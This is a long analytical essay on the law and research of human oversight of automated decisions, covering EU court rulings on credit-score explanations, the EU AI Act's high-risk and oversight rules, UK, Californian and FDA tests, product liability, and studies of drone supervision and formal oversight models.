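In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency also said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain the assessment.

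An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was insufficient. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

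The Court of Justice did not require such a technical disclosure. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let them contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

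The Bayreuth court ordered an explanation of this kind two months later. For each item of data, the agency had to state what the woman's score would have been without it. If several similar items made no difference individually, the agency had to state what the score would have been without all of them. To see why this second rule is needed, suppose a lender requires a score of 95.

| Data left out of the calculation | Score |
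|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| First unpaid phone bill | 90 |
| Second unpaid phone bill | 90 |
| Both unpaid phone bills | 97 |
| Recent loan applications | 92 |

The formula deducts a total of seven points for unpaid bills, however many there are. An item-by-item list would suggest that the bills were irrelevant, even though the applicant would have got the loan without them. The method still misses combinations of different kinds of data, a problem Van Huffelen raised about the Dutch scores, but it tells the applicant which entries are worth disputing. The court also awarded the woman €3,000 for the distress of being refused everywhere without knowing why.

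### Weighing trade secrets

Credit agencies have a reasonable interest in secrecy, since a competitor could copy a published formula and applicants might learn to game it. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, an agency that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not settle the outcome in advance, so the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

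This arrangement has an advantage over giving the applicant only a summary. An agency could give CK a clear but false account of its calculation, and she could not tell. A regulator with the formula can run it on her data and compare the results. But the regulator needs the staff and expertise to do so. CK's dispute over a €10 contract had also already produced an unenforced court ruling more than five years before the Court of Justice answered.

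### The duty to explain and the evidence

The SCHUFA judgment places the duty to explain a score on the company that has the formula, but this explanation leaves out part of the reason for a refusal. In the invented example, the agency can tell the applicant that the unpaid bills lowered the score by seven points. Only the lender knows that it required a score of 95, or whether it also considered its own records, so the applicant has to combine information from both.

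Newer systems may involve many more companies. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot (2026) describe decisions produced by a chain of models, data sources, software services and human interventions. The organisation that has to explain the outcome often lacks the evidence to do so. Its logs may record what went into an AI service and what came out, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved or the thresholds applied. The provider may later update the model, so that a system tested in spring behaves differently by autumn.

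Jankov and Piernot do not measure how common this is, but where it happens, a court can't help by ordering disclosure, because nobody kept the record. In OQ's case, SCHUFA had the information and refused to disclose it, so a court could order it to. A lender's contract could prevent this problem by requiring the provider to keep old versions and hand over the relevant records, much as Germany's new law requires agencies to keep theirs for a year.

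Staff who talk to customers can lack an explanation even when the company has one. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied three workplaces where experts had to present AI decisions they could not easily overrule: a large German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods company. At the bank, Mayer interviewed 55 loan consultants and 15 customers and observed the work for about 31 days between 2019 and 2025.

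The bank had handed its loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. Consultants entered the customer's data and clicked "make a decision". If the tool rejected the loan, it produced a page of bullet points that approximated the reasons. These often made little sense to the consultants. One consultant could not understand why the tool had cited an "unstable financial situation" when rejecting a customer with an above-average income and no debts.

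Many consultants kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave their own reasons. One convenient reason was that inflation had led to new income thresholds. "How should the customer know?" one consultant asked. Another told a customer that the problem was his credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about.

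An invented reason can be worse than none because it leads the customer to correct something that did not cause the refusal. It also falls far short of explaining what the company "actually applied". The consultants invented reasons partly out of confusion and partly because they feared that customers who knew the software decided would stop needing them. Bankers in the American interview study were in the same position, but the German study also includes observations of how employees responded.

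Explanations did improve at the plant-breeding company. Its seed sorters also hid the tool's output at first, and gave managers vague answers about the colour of the seeds. But they worked with the same managers regularly, and the managers' questions led them to start using the tool's graphs in their explanations. Bank customers usually came once and either accepted the answer or tried another bank, so the consultants rarely learned that their explanations had failed. We can't prove from one case of each kind that repeated contact made the difference, but the comparison gives a plausible reason not to rely on customers' complaints to expose bad explanations.

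### British and Californian tests of human involvement

A company can avoid rules on automated decisions by involving a person, so those rules need a test for whether that person contributes to the decision. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes credit scoring. The Act does not list what a reviewer must be able to do, though ministers may make regulations about which cases count as meaningful human involvement. In earlier guidance, the British regulator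 said reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation.

The Act also permits most solely automated decisions if people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. A British lender can therefore usually automate refusals openly, and has less reason than a German one to employ someone just to approve them.

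California's privacy regulator has written the most specific test. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, must give people notice and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. The rules do not apply if a human is involved in the decision, which requires that the person:

- knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision;
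- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Lending is also on the list of significant decisions, but the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and credit-reporting laws already cover, so the rules will probably affect employers and landlords more than banks.

These requirements closely match the premises of the argument for subordination but leave out time. The German loan consultants would fail the test because they had no authority to change the result, and their involvement would hardly count as meaningful in Britain either.

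A harder case is a reviewer who has full authority, opens every file and follows the score 99% of the time. That reviewer could pass the Californian test, which depends mainly on what the person can do and whether they analyse the case. The score would probably still count as a decision under the SCHUFA test, which depends on the score's influence on the outcome. However, a high agreement rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because a careful reviewer would also usually agree with an accurate score.

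A lender could test its reviewers with pairs of files that are identical except for the score. Reviewers are following the score if they approve the file with the high score and refuse the other, and they are exercising their own judgement if the income and debts in the file lead them to the same decision on both.

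## The EU AI Act's rules for assisting systems and human oversight

Data protection law covers decisions about particular people, and an organisation can sometimes avoid its limits on automated decisions by having a person take part. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Its main duties fall on the deployer and on the provider, the organisation that makes a system available. Having a person supervise the system does not remove those duties, but the Act exempts some systems that play a small enough part in a decision.

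### Which assisting systems are exempt

Apart from bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside assessment before sale, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight fields, including employment, essential services, migration and justice.

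Software that reads scans would normally be high-risk as a medical device. Annex III lists credit scoring and evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, and the latter probably covers models like the Dutch one. A lawyer's drafting tool is not on the list, because the entry on justice concerns judicial authorities and alternative dispute resolution. The entry on health insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing, so software that proposes denying claims may fall outside it.

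The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. A provider cannot make a system low-risk by requiring a person to approve its output.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, lists four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one. The draft guidelines give examples of these conditions.

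| Condition | May be exempt | Not exempt on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files visa documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposes a substantially different result |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposes outcomes in live cases |
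| Prepares an assessment | Shows an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends an outcome in a particular case |

Suppose a provider sells a benefits office software that shows officials the relevant law and the office's internal guidelines for each application. The Commission's draft treats this as preparation, because the software supplies general information and does not evaluate the applicant. If the provider adds a line that reads "probably not entitled", the software evaluates a particular case, and the Commission considers that such an output plays "a decisive role" in the decision. The system is then high-risk, even if an official must approve every refusal and is free to ignore the line.

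The provider could not avoid this by selling the legal search and the evaluation as separate modules. Under the draft, components that jointly influence a decision count as one system, and the same applies to AI agents that work together.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. A model like the Dutch one, which scored families partly on their income and debts, therefore could not qualify for the exemption.

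This exception can also apply to software that checks human reviewers. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find recruitment decisions that depart from its usual pattern, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That is profiling, so the system is high-risk. A deployer therefore has reason to be cautious about using AI to identify reviewers who approve everything unread. It can learn much the same without AI by planting known errors and checking which reviewers miss them.

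Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document the assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must submit. They no longer have to summarize their grounds, so the public can see which condition a provider relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies.

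A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. A deployer that changes a system's purpose can also take on the provider's duties, for example if a council uses a general chatbot to assess benefit applications. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

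### What the overseer needs

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
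- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14's duty on automation bias is quite weak. A provider could arguably meet it with an on-screen warning, although people who know about the bias can still have it. The article also requires oversight to be effective but gives no measure of effectiveness, such as the share of errors that reviewers catch.

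For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Since police are among the most likely users, the exemption could remove much of the protection.

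The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The amendment softened a broader duty to train staff. Organisations now need only support their staff's "AI literacy", without guaranteeing any level of it, but they must still appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems.

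Articles 14 and 26 together cover most premises of the argument for subordination but, like California's rules, do not mention time for review. A deployer that gives overseers too little time has arguably not given them the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. If support does not include time, a well-trained doctor with full authority could still sign a denial every 1.2 seconds.

According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams that need to document their human oversight typically point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart shows who is assigned to oversee the system, but not whether that person is able to do so.

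Deployers must also keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's summary, *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Disputes often last longer. In the Dutch childcare reviews, an objection and an appeal together took more than 13 months on average, so a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them before the court ruled. The logs record how the system operated and need not show how long the reviewer looked at the output or what they changed. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified the result.

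Neither article places a duty on the individual overseer. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", which include providers and deployers. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". When an employed radiologist or benefits official uses a system, the employer is normally the deployer. A doctor in solo practice would be the deployer and have all of a deployer's duties.

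Fines under the AI Act therefore normally go to the organisations that built the system and set up the review. But the Act does not protect overseers from other laws. An employer can still discipline a careless reviewer, and a patient can sue a doctor for negligence.

### The affected person's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

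Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it still applies when a human signs the decision. The right to know the system's role also helps when a signed decision does not show what the system contributed. But a benefits office that kept no record of what the official saw would struggle to explain that role truthfully.

A Dutch parent could have used a right like the one in Article 86 to ask whether a model had selected her file. The authority might have replied that the official based the decision on her documents, and that the model only determined whose documents to read. If courts accepted that argument, Article 86 would not protect people whom a screening system selects, even though the selection may be what harmed them.

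The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It also excludes software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient cannot use Article 86 to ask how AI affected the reading of a scan. Systems exempt under Article 6(3) are excluded too, so a provider that wrongly claims that exemption deprives people of both the human overseer and the explanation.

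### The postponed dates

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products on 2 August 2027. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because of a lack of technical standards detailing how providers can comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on providers' quality management.

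The amendment postponed Articles 6, 14 and 26 but not Article 86, which formally began to apply in August 2026. However, the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. A person who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face that objection.

Many systems already on the market will have even longer. The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly. According to the amendment, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one unit before the relevant date can go on selling identical ones. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer, however, could keep using an unchanged recruitment system that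 was put on the market in 2027 indefinitely, without the Act's duties on human oversight.

Providers update AI products often, and some updates will count as significant design changes. But the rule still gives providers a reason to postpone a redesign, even one that would make the system easier to oversee.

### The American test for clinical software

American law treats some medical software in nearly the opposite way. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Excluded software does not need the FDA clearance that many devices require.

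To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic test. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, according to wording reproduced by the law firm Hooper Lundy, its purpose must include enabling the professional "to independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software. A program that flags brain bleeds on scans analyses medical images, so it remains a device even if a radiologist checks every flag.

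The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the January 6 document did not mention AI. They consider it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without first asking for public comment.

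Under one change, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The change makes sense because inventing alternatives would not help the doctor, but a single answer is also easier to accept without thinking.

The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers time pressure mainly under the criterion about independent review, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to check the basis of the advice. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. Covington expects the FDA to regulate much the same software as before, and notes that the agency still has not said when a decision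 is "time critical".

In the EU, a doctor's ability to check a program's recommendation makes no difference to how the program is classified. A program that reads a patient's notes, recommends an antibiotic and cites the treatment guideline it used would normally be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and therefore high-risk from August 2028. In the United States, the same program may fall outside device regulation if the doctor has an hour to look up the guideline, but probably not if the patient is in septic shock.

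The American test is closer to the argument for subordination, because it depends on whether the clinician can check the advice and has time to do so. But it covers the software's purpose and design, not what clinicians do with it. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the FDA recommends that makers disclose information including the intended patients, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. That account helps a doctor decide whether to use the program. To check one of the program's recommendations, the doctor also needs the patient facts and medical evidence behind it, which an opaque system may not show.

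### Whether the exemptions are proportionate

The preamble to the AI Act justifies the exemptions on the ground that some tasks are so narrow that they pose little risk even in a sensitive field. Providers of high-risk systems have to write technical documentation, manage risks and assess whether the system complies. Requiring all this for a tool that finds duplicate attachments would be wasteful, and small public offices might go without the tool. Making overseers watch a filing program would also leave them less attention for the scores that high-risk systems produce.

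The exemption also gives providers a reason to build software that does less. A provider that removes the "probably not entitled" line avoids the high-risk duties, and the official has to form a judgement without that suggestion. This protects the official's authority better than a warning about automation bias would.

A clerical task can still decide a case if the rules punish missing paperwork. Suppose an exempt program files 12 documents for each of 10,000 applications and misplaces 0.5% of the documents. About 5.8% of the applications (1 − 0.995¹²), or roughly 580, will reach the official with at least one document missing. Even a careful official can't see what is missing, and may refuse a family that sent everything. In the Dutch scandal, parents lost benefits after the authority mislaid documents they had sent. The draft guidelines bar an exempt filing tool from hiding documents, but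 the official still won't know when the tool has misplaced one.

Two of the four conditions could also encourage nominal review. A tool that improves human work, or compares it with past decisions, qualifies only if a person has finished the work first. An employer could have officials click a provisional decision in two seconds and then run the software, supposedly to check it. The Commission anticipates part of this problem by requiring that any review prompted by a pattern-detecting tool be "meaningful and comprehensive" and that an improvement not alter anyone's legal or economic position. But an authority would need the time records to discover that the first decision was a sham, and the provider may never see those records.

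This objection applies more strongly to the American exclusion, because the maker benefits from the doctor's supposed ability to check the advice. If doctors stop checking, the software stays outside device regulation until the FDA concludes that it no longer meets the test, while the doctors remain responsible for their decisions. This resembles Green's complaint about oversight policies. The FDA could address the objection by asking makers to test their software with doctors on cases where some recommendations are wrong, and to publish how many of the errors the doctors caught. That would cost far less than a full device review.

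### Proposals for effective oversight

Article 14 does not define effective oversight, so researchers have tried to define it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding aims. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone.

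The aim an organisation chooses affects how it judges a reviewer. The weaker of the two invented reviewers would look useful to a deployer that measured only error detection, but she would fail a test of synergy because her mistaken changes outnumbered the errors she caught.

Gaube and colleagues also divide the work among several people, so that it does not all fall on whoever approves the output. They distinguish three layers:

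- *real-time* oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs before they do harm;
- *systemic* oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or the task redesigned;
- *compliance* oversight, in which someone enforces the law and contracts.

In the hospital example, the AI system marks suspected bleeding on head scans and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for a decline in the system's performance. The senior radiologist can discover from 500 scans that the system misses a certain kind of bleed, which nobody could learn from one scan. If the hospital employed only the first radiologist, each miss would look like that person's mistake.

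The framework is a proposal, and its template for documenting oversight does not show that the oversight works. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. They also accept that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, in which case adding more layers will not help. Green asked for evidence that the proposed overseers can do the job, and the Commission could require it in the guidelines it still has to publish on Articles 14 and 26.

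### Who compensates the injured

Fines under the AI Act go into public funds, and the Act gives injured people no claim for damages. They have to rely on other laws, the newest of which is the Product Liability Directive of 2024. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the provider as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

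The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so software sold earlier stays under the older rules. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until the same date to put it into national law. If a country is late, a patient there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

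Suppose a defective program clears a scan that shows a bleed, the radiologist carelessly agrees, and the patient suffers brain damage. The radiologist's fault does not reduce the provider's liability to the patient, although the provider may try to recover part of the money from the hospital. The provider can still argue that the program was not defective, because it was meant for a radiologist who would also read the scan, and nobody could expect it to find every bleed.

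The directive helps patients answer such arguments. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the provider refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered. A breach of Article 14 might count, but Article 14 will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, nearly 20 months after the directive does.

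The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, which are the usual harms in credit, benefits and recruitment. Someone refused credit has to rely on data protection law, as the woman in Bayreuth did when she won €3,000. A family that wrongly loses a benefit has to bring a claim against the state under national law.

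A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, a court could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

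Even so, the proposal would have done little for people harmed by AI systems in subordinate roles. According to its preamble, it did not need to cover cases in which the system only gave advice and a person assessed it before acting, because the victim could trace the damage to that person. That assumes the victim can find out what the person saw and why they agreed. Victims must now prove fault under each country's ordinary rules, and the employee who signed off on the decision is often the only person whose name they know.

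## An experiment in supervising a drone

The EU AI Act requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output and to stop the system, but does not specify how many alternative actions the overseer must have. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of available options affects a supervisor's sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, while an AI system left each person one, two, four or all six of the possible actions.

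Participants with one option decided faster and more accurately, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those with two or more options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without necessarily weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

### Ten flights

The researchers recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded four who did not want their data used and two who had technical problems. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, describes the method in more detail.

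Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a drone flying by itself. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signaled a problem, such as strong wind, a broken camera or a nearby obstacle. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six possible actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. They then explained their decision in writing and learned whether the drone had survived.

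In each of the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the AI system always left that action available. Participants who were given one option just had to press the button that worked, so the design almost guaranteed their higher accuracy.

More surprisingly, people with two options did not do significantly better over the nine flights than people with six. This is probably because the system kept the wrong actions that people in an earlier study had chosen most often, and removed those that few people would have picked anyway. In the companion paper's statistical model, accuracy in the first flight was about a half with two options, which is no better than guessing, and about a third with six, which is twice as good as guessing. The difference in accuracy had almost disappeared by the later flights.

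Late in the experiment, participants who had one option decided slightly faster, in about 2.9 seconds compared with about 3.5 for the others. But those with one option also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and both differences grew over the ten flights. The session lasted 40 minutes, so it cannot show how years of such work would affect someone.

### The crash nobody could prevent

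The researchers wanted every group to rate its responsibility for a crash, but participants with one option would hardly ever have seen a crash. The researchers therefore made every action fail in the tenth flight, including some that looked plausible. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants who had one option agreed less than each of the other groups. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and that they could have foreseen or understood it. These answers fit the causal and epistemic conditions of moral responsibility.

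Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but participants with six options felt more responsible for it than participants with one. Faas and colleagues write that people felt morally responsible "only when they had a meaningful choice", but no choice on that flight could have saved the drone. The result suggests instead that people feel responsible when they think they had a choice.

That is a problem for the paper's advice to designers. A choice is meaningful if the options lead to different results and the person has some basis for preferring one. A false choice, which Faas and colleagues call a "pseudo-choice", only appears to meet these conditions. Suppose an insurer gives its doctors two buttons, "deny" and "deny and invite further records". Both deny the claim, but a doctor who chooses carefully between them may still feel that the denial was her decision. In Elish's moral crumple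 zone, other people blame the operator, and a false choice could lead operators to blame themselves as well.

Faas and colleagues warn designers against adding pseudo-choices and argue that oversight based on such choices should not satisfy the AI Act. But a designer could not detect a pseudo-choice by asking supervisors whether they feel responsible, because the participants in this experiment who had several options also felt responsible.

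The groups also reached the last flight with different histories. Participants with one option could crash on earlier flights only by rejecting the action or running out of time, so most of them had their first crash on the last flight. Many of the others had already crashed several drones and read why each time. Someone who has made four mistakes may well assume that the fifth crash is also their fault. If the single option had sometimes failed on earlier flights, the researchers could have separated the effect of having no choice from the effect of having made no mistakes.

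### Refusing every option

Participants rejected all the available actions in less than 2% of decisions, even allowing for inconsistencies in the paper's figures. The paper gives the total as 44 of 2,800 decisions, but its counts for the four groups add up to 50: 22 with one option, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six. The 2,800 decisions also correspond to the 280 people recruited, not the 274 analysed.

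Faas and colleagues think people seldom refused because refusing was a pseudo-choice that could not save the drone. That seems right. Participants with one option had even less reason to refuse, since the system had never been wrong. Their obedience is therefore poor evidence of automation bias. It is also no evidence that they were good supervisors, because they never faced a bad recommendation that they could have replaced with a better one.

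Accuracy improved significantly only when people had no choice left, so Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human supervisor in such cases. A perfect system would not need one, since a person could only make its results worse. But suppose the system's single option is wrong on 5 flights in 100, and people choosing freely are wrong on 30. Restricting them to that option still saves 25 more drones, but leaves them no way to save the other five.

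A supervisor who sees the recommendation and can still choose something else might rescue some of those five, but might also override some good recommendations. Radiologists and lawyers usually work this way, but the experiment had no such group because participants could not select the actions the system had greyed out.

The study also has more familiar limits. The participants were laypeople, and the drone was simulated, so a crash hurt nobody. The ratings are self-reports, and the word "responsible" is ambiguous. A person can say that a storm was responsible for a flood without thinking the storm did wrong. Participants rated the AI system and its developer as equally responsible, and Faas and colleagues infer that people treated the system as a moral agent. But participants may only have meant that the system contributed to the crash. The questionnaire also asked about blame and punishment,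 and those answers would be better evidence, but the paper does not report them.

The paper is also inconsistent about the ratings of the AI system. The abstract states that they did not change with the number of options, but the results include a significant difference between one option and six. The researchers also did not ask about the organisation that employs the supervisor, which decides how many options the supervisor gets.

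### Monitoring, choosing and being consulted

Felt responsibility changed between one option and two, but not significantly between two and six. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, presents a mathematical model of human oversight that also separates having one option from having two or more.

Chiodo and colleagues borrow from computability theory, which studies what problems a program can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a query to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. They treat the AI system as the program and the human as the oracle. They do not assume that the human's answers are right, or even consistent.

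A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the program does not count. The paper distinguishes three arrangements by their number of real queries and illustrates them with a route planner in a car.

| Arrangement | Real queries | Borrowed notion | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function | Shows one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
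| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Many-one reduction | Shows several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | Several, perhaps with no fixed limit | Turing reduction | Learns that the driver wants to visit a sibling, asks when, with whom and with what luggage, and may suggest the train |

A total function gives a result for every input. In trivial monitoring, the program therefore determines the result without the human, who can only stop it from taking effect. A reduction solves one problem by using answers to another. In a many-one reduction, the program does its own work, makes one query and returns the answer as the result. In a Turing reduction, it can make as many queries as it needs, and each can depend on earlier answers.

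In these terms, the participants with one option were monitors, and the others performed an endpoint action. But the tenth flight shows that this classification depends on what counts as the result. The choice among six options was a real query if the result is the manoeuvre the drone makes, but if the result is whether the drone crashes, there was no real query and everyone was only monitoring. The insurer with two buttons could similarly claim that its doctors make a real choice, because each button sends a different letter. To reject that claim, a regulator would have to define the result as whether the insurer pays.

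The definition can also be used to identify arrangements in which the human has no influence, but not those in which the human has influence and never uses it. Chiodo and colleagues say the banks in the SCHUFA case slipped from endpoint action into trivial monitoring because they simply applied the score. But by the paper's own definition, a bank that could have lent to someone with a low score still faced a real query.

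The number of questions also doesn't measure how much a person contributes. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a route planner asking 20 yes-or-no questions fixed in advance is mathematically close to one offering a single choice from 2²⁰ routes, or just over a million. A driver can answer 20 questions but cannot read a million routes, so the mathematics has to be combined with facts about people.

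### Five types of failure

For those facts, Chiodo and colleagues list five types of failure:

- *the machine*, such as biased outputs or inputs that its designers did not expect;
- *the process and workflow*, such as too little time to react or too little power to intervene;
- *the interface*, such as incomplete outputs or insufficient training;
- *the human*, such as fatigue, automation bias or a lack of courage;
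- *outside circumstances*, such as unreasonable laws or pressure from the employer.

The list began with ethics advice that one of the researchers gave to more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. Developers at these start-ups often dismissed a possible failure as "human error, and not a problem in our technology". The researchers then compared the list with earlier studies. The list is useful for finding causes but does not show which ones are common.

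The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 involved four of the five types. The detector worked, but its message read only "fire" and didn't give the exact location. The employee who saw it was on his third day and working alone. French alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so he had to send a guard to look, which meant a six-minute climb. The guard went up to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager did not answer. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade.

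An investigator who looked only for the last human mistake would stop at the phone call, but better training or an exact location in the message might have kept the call from mattering. In the Uber crash that Elish discusses, the driver had been looking down for about six seconds, so better attention might have helped, but the car's first warning came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Whether consultation blurs responsibility

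Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the system is doing and gives the person a chance to steer it. But they argue that explaining more of the outcome in this way unavoidably makes legal responsibility less clear. If a person acts only once, at the end, that person's contribution is clear, though the system's own work remains one large black box. If the two exchange many questions and answers, a log explains more of the outcome, but each answer influences the next question, so it becomes hard to tell which contribution caused the harm.

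This trade-off does not follow from the mathematics, because the model counts real queries but does not measure responsibility or explanation. The argument for it therefore needs separate support, and a single counterexample is enough to show that the trade-off is avoidable.

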